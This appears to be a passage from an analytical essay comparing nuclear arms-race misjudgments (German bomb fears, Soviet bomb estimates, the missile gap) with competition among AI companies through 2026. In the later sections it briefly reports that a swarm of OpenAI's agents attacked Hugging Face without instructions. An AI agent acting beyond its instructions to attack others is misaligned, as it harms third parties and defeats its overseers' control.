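Those motives may have been present earlier too. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, although Rotblat was writing decades later and didn't claim to remember the exact words. Arjun Makhijani, who interviewed several of the project's scientists, notes that officials specifically discussed bombing the Japanese fleet at Truk, a base in the Pacific, but considered using the bomb on Germany only vaguely. That looks odd for a weapon meant to counter Germany. However, a reason given in the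 minutes of the 1943 meeting about Truk was that Germany could learn more than Japan from a bomb that failed to explode, which fits with fear.

According to the CERN Courier, a physics magazine, many project scientists in 1944 were worrying less about a German bomb and more about a nuclear arms race after the war. Few of them questioned whether to continue. Fear of a particular rival can therefore start a program that continues after the rival drops out, because by then the people working on it have found other reasons to do so.

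### Expecting a long monopoly

After 1945, the United States made the opposite mistake and underestimated its rival. It was the only country with the bomb, and its officials and scientists had to guess how long that would last. War on the Rocks, an online national security publication, gives the guesses of Groves and President Truman, Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* gives those of several physicists, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the CIA's. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

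| Who made the estimate | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| CIA analysts | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | At least 2 years too late |
| CIA analysts | July 1948 to September 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 possible | Nearly 4 years too late |
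| Groves | End of the war | About 1965 | About 16 years too late |
| Truman | End of the war | Never | – |

Compton and Groves had both been among the most cautious about Germany. Compton feared in 1942 that Germany was a year ahead, yet in 1948 he told a reporter that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970. Groves had demanded near-certainty before he would rule out a German bomb, but he then predicted that the Soviet Union would not have one for 20 years because he doubted that Soviet industry could support the work.

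Their own project had changed what they knew about the task. Rotblat, too, had concluded that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, his fear that Germany would get it first was groundless. That reasoning was sound for Germany but failed for the Soviet Union. As Steury points out, Soviet scientists had help from spies, published American information and captured German experts. They also knew that a bomb could work, which was a great advantage.

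The CIA's analysts relied heavily on the assumption that the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign sources, and prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore on Soviet territory. Then a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The entire American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of it. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have that much ore and kept their estimate. They were wrong, because Soviet miners were already working lower-grade deposits in the Urals.

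The estimates also became more precise as they became less accurate. In 1946 the analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953, but by 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948) called a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Moore and Healy call this kind of excessive certainty overprecision. After the Soviet test, Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, used the mid-1950 date to tell Congress that he had been wrong by only a few months.

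After the United States won the race to the first atomic bomb, its officials overestimated how long their lead would last. There is little sign that this made them hurry. The CIA office responsible for intelligence estimates wrote about 80 of them between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. Overconfidence seems to have made officials inattentive, and the harm came when their error was exposed.

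### From overconfidence to the hydrogen bomb

Burr (2009) uses declassified documents to show how quickly American estimates changed. An American weather plane picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test on September 3, 1949. Few people knew about it, and on September 20 a CIA office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later. By early October, Air Force intelligence was reporting that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic bombs to the northwestern United States and return. But the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

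In about two weeks, American intelligence went from underestimating the Soviet program to overestimating it. The test proved that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but not how many it had. According to Burr, Soviet leaders had hoped to keep the test secret so that the United States would have no reason to speed up. After Truman revealed it, they tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947.

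The argument in Washington now turned to the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that American scientists had studied since the war without giving it high priority. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build it. Most of them argued that if the Soviet Union used such a weapon, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate effectively. Military leaders and members of Congress pressed for the new bomb, and Truman decided to go ahead at a short meeting on January 31, 1950. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and concluded that he had no choice.

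By this account, the mere possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was enough to persuade Truman to pursue one, though he had once thought the Soviet Union would never build even an atomic bomb. He didn't ask how likely the United States was to succeed first. Oppenheimer's committee had given a reason to think that coming second would be tolerable, but the shock of learning about the Soviet atomic test the previous autumn made that argument harder to accept. The test also led to NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending.

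This fear had a better basis than the fear of Germany. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* dates the first Soviet thermonuclear test to August 1953, nine months after the first American one. Soviet scientists didn't test a design as advanced as the American one until 1955, but they had begun work before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, correct information about the Soviet Union would have given Truman more reason to go ahead.

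Getting the bomb also made the Soviet Union bolder. Burr cites evidence that it gave Stalin more confidence when he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks later. American politicians and officers began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. They most feared a surprise attack that would destroy American bombers on their bases before they could strike back.

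The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes a December 1957 estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. From 1960, analysts counted launchers instead of missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the later estimates with the number of launchers analysts eventually concluded the Soviet Union had at the time, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the August 1960 figures. The table shows how the estimate for mid-1961 fell. The last estimate, except for its Air Force figure, describes the force in September 1961.

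| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| **Later count for mid-1961** | **4** | | |

Even the lowest figure in the 1960 estimates was more than ten times too high. The analysts knew from radar and radio signals that the Soviet Union was testing a powerful, reliable missile, so they expected it to deploy the missile widely. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile, because this one was enormous and its supercooled fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long.

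No one had found an operational Soviet launch site. In the spring of 1960, a team from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range. One CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no trace of them. But American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The CIA later acknowledged that the estimators had decided a lack of firm evidence did not mean the missiles weren't there. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany in 1944.

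Even a partial search that found no missile sites was evidence that the Soviet force was small. Suppose the Soviet Union had 150 launchers in groups of eight, the size of the sites it was building by 1961, for a total of about 19 sites. If American intelligence could have recognized any site in a randomly chosen 10% of the likely areas, it would have had only a 14% chance of missing all 19. With 50% coverage, the chance falls to about one in 500,000. The real odds were less clear because the Soviet Union could have hidden its sites in places it knew the planes had not reached.

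The estimators were also under pressure to produce a number. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no figures because the evidence was so fragmentary. He felt he had to give them because the Soviet ICBM was the one threat the United States couldn't answer.

### Who used the alarm

The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the United States to overestimate Soviet strength. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact, though he didn't have the missiles he advertised. Stalin had the opposite incentive and had kept a real bomb secret. Both cases fit Fearon's point that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength. A state may hide its strength to avoid provoking a race, or exaggerate it to deter an attack or win concessions.

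Americans also used the estimates for their own purposes. Air Force generals said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy the forces the United States needed to retaliate, and influential senators, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, supported them. When CIA director Allen Dulles presented lower figures in January 1960, Johnson opened the hearing by asking why the basis for the estimates had changed. The defense secretary had said that analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Dulles answered that the lower figures also rested on new evidence, but the change looked to the administration's critics like a way to make the missile gap disappear.

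Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate, and write that these footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The lowest numbers were closest to the truth, but that doesn't mean the Army and Navy had reasoned better. Fear of falling behind was probably sincere in many cases, but it was also useful to people who wanted a larger budget or a political issue.

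### What the satellites changed

In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. The flights over the Soviet Union stopped, so the United States lost its best source of evidence while trying to settle the question. In August, a satellite from the secret Corona program returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and their quality soon improved.

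Other evidence also indicated that the Soviet ICBM force was small. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and the ICBM force hardly existed. Analysts also saw signs that a new type of missile had exploded at the test range in October 1960, which suggested that the Soviet Union was not relying on the old one.

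The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) ended the controversy over Soviet missile numbers with an estimate of 10 to 25 launchers, based on coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. The analysts also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the later count was 91. Good evidence brought most of the government close to the truth within a few months, but the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a higher number, rejected the new figures and forecast about 250.

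### Whether American building slowed

An inflated fear of Soviet missiles was probably not the main reason for building American ones, because the new estimate didn't lead to cuts. In the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), a memorandum dated two days after the estimate, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked President Kennedy for more missiles. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* lists McNamara's request for the 1963 budget, which included 150 Minuteman ICBMs and six submarines carrying Polaris missiles.

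McNamara had sent out a draft of the plan in August, before the estimate, and two days were hardly enough to rewrite it. But the build-up continued in the following years. Zuckert (1962), the Air Force secretary, described a three-year build-up toward 800 Minutemen. Several years later, McNamara recommended keeping the force at 1,000 and fitting 400 of the missiles with several warheads each (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). At the height of the alarm, a government advisory committee had called for 600 ICBMs, according to *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958). The United States ended up with many more than that after learning that the gap had never existed.

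The information may still have had an effect. The September 1961 estimate still predicted that the Soviet Union would want several hundred launchers and could add 100 or more a year from 1963. American missiles took years to build, so planners had to consider that future force. The build-up might also have been larger without the correction. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), General Curtis LeMay complained that McNamara's plan was substantially below what the services had recommended.

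Military usefulness doesn't fully explain the number of missiles either. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, budget director Kermit Gordon wrote of a growing recognition that further additions would serve no useful purpose. His figures showed that, under expected conditions, American forces would kill 158 million Soviet citizens with 950 Minuteman missiles, 164 million with 1,200, and 115 million with none. Gordon thought a slower build-up "may now be acceptable to the Congress and the public" if the president strongly supported it. His wording suggests that politics had helped keep the program going after the military case for more missiles had weakened.

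The correction may also have frightened the Soviet Union. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about his motives. He wanted to protect Cuba, but many think he was also trying to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which couldn't reach the United States from Soviet territory but could from Cuba. The information that reassured the United States may therefore have led the Soviet Union to take a dangerous risk, much as a laggard does in some of the mathematical models.

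### How far the comparison with AI goes

Three episodes are too few to show how often leaders misjudge a rival. They are also famous partly because the estimates were so wrong, and correct estimates get less attention. The accounts of all three episodes rely mainly on American records. In Soviet records, for example, Soviet conduct during the missile gap might look more like fear of a much stronger opponent than an attempt to seem ahead.

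Building a bomb also carries a different kind of danger from building advanced AI. Manhattan Project physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations convinced them it wouldn't. After that, they had no reason to think that finishing the weapon quickly would make them lose control of it. Overestimating Germany or the Soviet Union could waste money and make war more likely, but an extra missile in its silo did not threaten its owner the way an uncontrollable AI might.

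The American build-up after 1961 is an imperfect guide to AI racing. Once the estimate was corrected and the missile gap disappeared, the United States still had plenty of other reasons to keep building, and could do so at little direct risk to itself. An AI developer that believes haste could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to slow down once it learns that its rival is far behind. But it may not slow down if, like the Air Force in 1961, it doesn't accept the new estimate.

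## What AI companies have said and done

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public many of the emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed Google. These emails deserve more weight than public statements, which probably overstate fear and understate ambition. An executive who claims to be hurrying out of fear of a reckless rival sounds more responsible than one who admits to wanting to win. A company's actions are better evidence than either emails or public statements, provided the company gives something up by taking them.

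### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

On May 25, 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman asked Elon Musk in an email whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that since it would happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-like pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email.

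Altman argued about who should win the race but did not estimate who would, which fits fear of falling behind. But he was also trying to recruit Musk, who was likely to find the argument persuasive. Musk later recalled that Google had employed about two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and that its co-founder Larry Page did not care about safety, according to Fortune (2023). Altman also wanted to be first, as well as to stop Google from being first. In another early email, which Tech Emails lists among the court exhibits, he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals.

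Musk's fear seems to have been sincere. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. The article also attributes to Musk a phrase about Demis Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but in the exhibit, colleagues use the phrase when telling Musk that they share his concern.

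The founders mostly seem to have underrated their own chances. OpenAI (2024) published a February 2016 email in which Musk wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Overestimating competitors may be harmless in an ordinary market, where it only makes a company work harder. In a race where haste is dangerous, it is the same error Americans made when they feared a German bomb, and it can lead the company that is ahead to take unnecessary risks.

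By January 2018 Musk was telling the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", according to Telecom Live's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman*. In December, ten months after leaving the board, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources" at "0%. Not 1%", and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk had given the nonprofit under $45 million, while other donors had contributed over $90 million.

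This pessimism also served Musk's interests. OpenAI wrote in a March 2024 post that he had wanted either full control or a merger with Tesla, his car company. When he left, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. His forecast was never fairly tested, because OpenAI did change dramatically. In 2019 it created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

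Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, was overconfident about the technology but not about who was ahead, the kind of mixed error that Moore and Healy found on hard tasks. In July 2017 he predicted that within three years AI would completely solve robotics and consistently win programming competitions. Neither happened in that time. He also believed that $10 billion of hardware would be more than enough to build AGI. Yet he estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, while OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. As a remedy, he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" by getting exclusive access to a new kind of chip.

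Microsoft, which was also behind, invested in OpenAI instead. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in a 2019 email about the scale of ambition at OpenAI and Google's two AI laboratories. Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI that year and later put in at least another $10 billion (Fortune, 2024). A company that is behind and buys part of one that is ahead is accepting something like a guaranteed share, although Microsoft's money also sped up the race.

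The emails are a selection of the founders' correspondence. OpenAI published some of them to discredit Musk's lawsuit and blacked out parts of others. The founders also wrote them when they were starting far behind Google, so the emails are weak evidence of what the same people believed once OpenAI was in front.

### Spending as though too little were the greater risk

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to produce their own chatbot. In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared one because Google's Gemini was improving quickly and Anthropic was growing. Both companies sped up when they were losing ground, which is what we would expect if fear of falling behind drives the race. But a company in any industry might do the same if it were losing customers.

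Sundar Pichai of Google told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He argued that Google could find other uses for the equipment if it built too much. Mark Zuckerberg similarly said in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that the risk of investing too little was higher. He worried that superintelligence would arrive early and Meta would be unprepared.

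Such reasoning can make ordinary commercial sense. Suppose a company must build data centers before it knows how much demand there will be. If it doesn't build and demand appears, it misses out on $60 billion in profit. If it builds and demand doesn't appear, it wastes only $15 billion, because it can use most of the equipment for something else. It should build if demand is more than 20% likely.

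If the company had no rival, its customers would wait, so building late would cost only $10 billion, and it should build early only if demand is more than 60% likely. A company that puts the chance at 40% would build early only because a rival could take its customers, which is racing in the sense used here. Overconfidence can also contribute, because a company that overestimates how many customers it will win will also overestimate its possible loss. Pichai's and Zuckerberg's statements don't show how much of the loss they feared would come from rivals, or how many customers they expected to win.

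Spending on AI has kept growing. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, puts AI-related borrowing in 2026 at more than $500 billion. It reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, nearly as much as Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost. Only 27% of the $8.9 billion went on serving paying customers, and the rest went on training, research, free users and other things.

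OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to the same article. That is about 80% worse than it had forecast, which implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion. OpenAI misjudged its finances, but that doesn't show that it overrated its chance of beating Anthropic or Google. Testing for mutual optimism would require adding up the companies' private forecasts of their market shares, which none of them has published.

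### Promises to slow down if others do

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A company that follows such a rule is cautious when ahead and hurries when the race is close, as we would expect if it feared falling behind. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way. If every developer adopted the rule, none would pause in a close race, which is when the danger is highest in that model.

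In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

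The signers asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, and the statement commits nobody to using them. Its main value may be that it lets rivals see each other's views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In a stag hunt, a public signature from a rival's chief scientist could supply some of the trust that a pause requires, though chief scientists don't usually make the final decision.

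Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's
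- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would make the later steps easier because they could check whether companies were keeping their promises. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without loss of their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

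Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk replied "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, which would leave them racing in private. Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also expressed support. Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist had signed the July statement, dissented. He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

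This much agreement is evidence against deadlock, in which companies would prefer to race even if their rivals were certain to stop. Martin sees a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. The statements fit a stag hunt equally well. The two games differ in whether a company would cheat if it were sure its rivals were holding back, and executives are unlikely to admit that their company would.

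A conditional promise also commits a company to little when the condition looks unlikely to be met. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, had dismissed an earlier promise by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". President Trump's opposition to a slowdown made the condition even less likely to be met.

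The restraint test depends on what a company would do if a limit bound everyone, and Amodei has avoided that question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that only the first reason disappears if China pauses too. He wants Amodei to state whether a pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable, and suspects that Amodei would still oppose it. If so, fear of a rival explains only part of Anthropic's speed, and the rest comes from the company wanting the technology soon.

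### How the companies behaved after calling for restraint

The table lists the main steps toward restraint in 2026 alongside some of the products released in the same months. Tech Trenches gives the dates of Anthropic's releases, and thezvi's *AI #196* mentions those of OpenAI and Google.

| Month | Restraint | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | – |
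| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | – |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay |
| November | Anthropic puts off training its next base model until January | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; OpenAI: Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2; Google: Gemini Neon |

The companies kept selling new models while they slowed some of the work on later ones. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, because Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time over safety and had said explicitly that training would continue. But it makes the restraint hard for outsiders to see, since product launches are public and only the company can see when a training run is postponed.

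OpenAI's two pauses are the most surprising conduct if fear of falling behind is all that drives the race. The first followed the Hugging Face attack, and the second followed further trouble with OpenAI's agents. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that AI companies had no such formal agreement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and that they had paused without knowing what standards their rivals followed.

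OpenAI paused briefly just after its own systems attacked somebody. Pausing while rivals race makes more sense if each company's AI adds its own danger, so the decision fits poorly with Altman's 2015 argument that AI would arrive whatever he did. Amodei rejects a similar fatalism in his November essay, where he criticizes people who treat AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster and argues that careful builders can change the odds. OpenAI had other reasons to pause, though. Another attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so a short pause may have been the cheapest choice even for a company thinking only about profit.

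*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He attributes the delay to higher standards for security and alignment, not to any incident. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a complete six-week stop would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

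UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept running smaller experiments that would make up for part of the delay. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Transferring staff may slow a company more than a late start does, since the engineers don't automatically return to capabilities work in January.

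METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a company that stopped for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its old pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic removed details about what was causing the speedup from the published review, partly so that rivals couldn't copy it.

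Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the training actually starts. It accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic reported a delay of more than a month in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators embedded in the companies could settle such questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let some in, but thezvi writes that neither has given them full employee access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In this small way, fear of rivals makes it harder for the companies to reassure others.

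The clearest sign of competitive pressure may be that Amodei would accept a much longer delay for Anthropic if its rivals had to accept it too. Anthropic has decided that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long, on every leading company. The restraint test predicts this preference for a company afraid of falling behind. But Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so the shorter wait may partly reflect caution about an untried rule. Anthropic has also given up nothing so far by supporting the longer wait, because Congress hasn't imposed it.

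Anthropic's treatment of Mythos suggests that companies took fewer risks when they were ahead. Amodei wrote in October that by holding the model back from February to June, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could wait because it had that lead. The two "code reds" came from companies that were losing ground to competitors. But OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, and nobody can tell whether it would have stopped for as long if it had been further behind. These few episodes also don't test whether being ahead makes companies more cautious, because nobody compared similar decisions by the same company when it was ahead and when it was behind.

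### The companies that are behind

Several companies outside the leading group opposed a freeze. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a National Public Radio report, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that if everyone stopped, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity, an American company, urged skepticism toward any firm seeking regulation that protects its own position.

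Refusing a limit that binds everyone probably isn't a sign of overconfidence here, even though the restraint test would treat it as one, because a freeze would not offer these companies an equal share. As in the first section's example, a company that is behind and would get very little from restraint should keep racing even if it correctly judges its chances to be poor. Showing that Cohere is overconfident would require knowing how likely it thinks it is to catch up.

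Companies shut out of a market have a different fear from the one Altman expressed in 2015. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that such companies can only sell themselves to a larger rival or close. They fear losing their businesses, and they could fear this just as much if the leaders were perfectly responsible, so evidence that Anthropic is careful would not reassure them.

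Whether a slowdown would hurt the leading companies depends on which companies it binds. Anthropic's six-week delay gives a rival six months behind a chance to close almost a quarter of the gap. According to UA.News, Amodei would rather the law require proper safeguards for training or deploying models above a certain capability level than limit how much computing power companies use. Companies below that level could keep catching up until they reached it. They would then have to pay for the same safeguards as much larger rivals, so the leaders might keep an advantage. The objections to a general freeze are strong, but they apply less to a limit on only the most advanced models.

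### Who profits from a slowdown

The leading AI companies might gain from slowing down even if AI were harmless. Világgazdaság argues that a slower race could make Anthropic more efficient by letting it earn more from the models it already has. About $6.5 billion of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026 did not serve paying customers. A company can't cut much of that spending alone without losing customers to a rival with better models, but it could if its rivals cut theirs too. Competitors ordinarily like agreements to compete less for this reason, and it is why consumers have already sued several of the companies.

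Stock-market listings make companies' motives harder to judge. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Critics suggested that Amodei's warnings were advertising, because calling a product too dangerous to build quickly makes it sound valuable. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes interpretations of the September essay ranging from a marketing ploy to a proposal far too weak for the danger. He calls its timing "impeccable" because recent hacks had made people receptive and China seemed too far behind to take advantage.

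Investors have reacted inconsistently. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the September essay, and he sees the listings as a strong incentive against slowing down. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, which is a real cost if he meant it. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking the MSCI stock indexes also had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises have also unsettled some startups that buy the companies' models.

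David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and write rules that protect it from competitors. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who doubts this because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the argument about AI is public. Both men could be partly right, since a rule can protect both the public and the company that sponsors it.

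The leaders' offers are weaker evidence of fear because a company that would save billions from a joint slowdown has a reason to propose one whether or not it worries about losing the race. Commercial gain explains the unilateral steps less well. Holding back Mythos gave competitors time to catch up, and OpenAI's pauses didn't oblige any rival to spend less.

### Trusting oneself and no one else

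Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. For example, when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and nobody has measured the effect independently.

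Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, which encourages its rivals to race on both superintelligence and safety. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because he considers even Anthropic's precautions inadequate and because Amodei himself says a company can influence others from second place.

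This motive resembles Tan's saviour premium, the extra reason a state has to go first if it thinks its own AI is safer. A company's leaders could have this motive without expecting to win or fearing for their profits. They would only need to think they were slightly more careful than anyone else.

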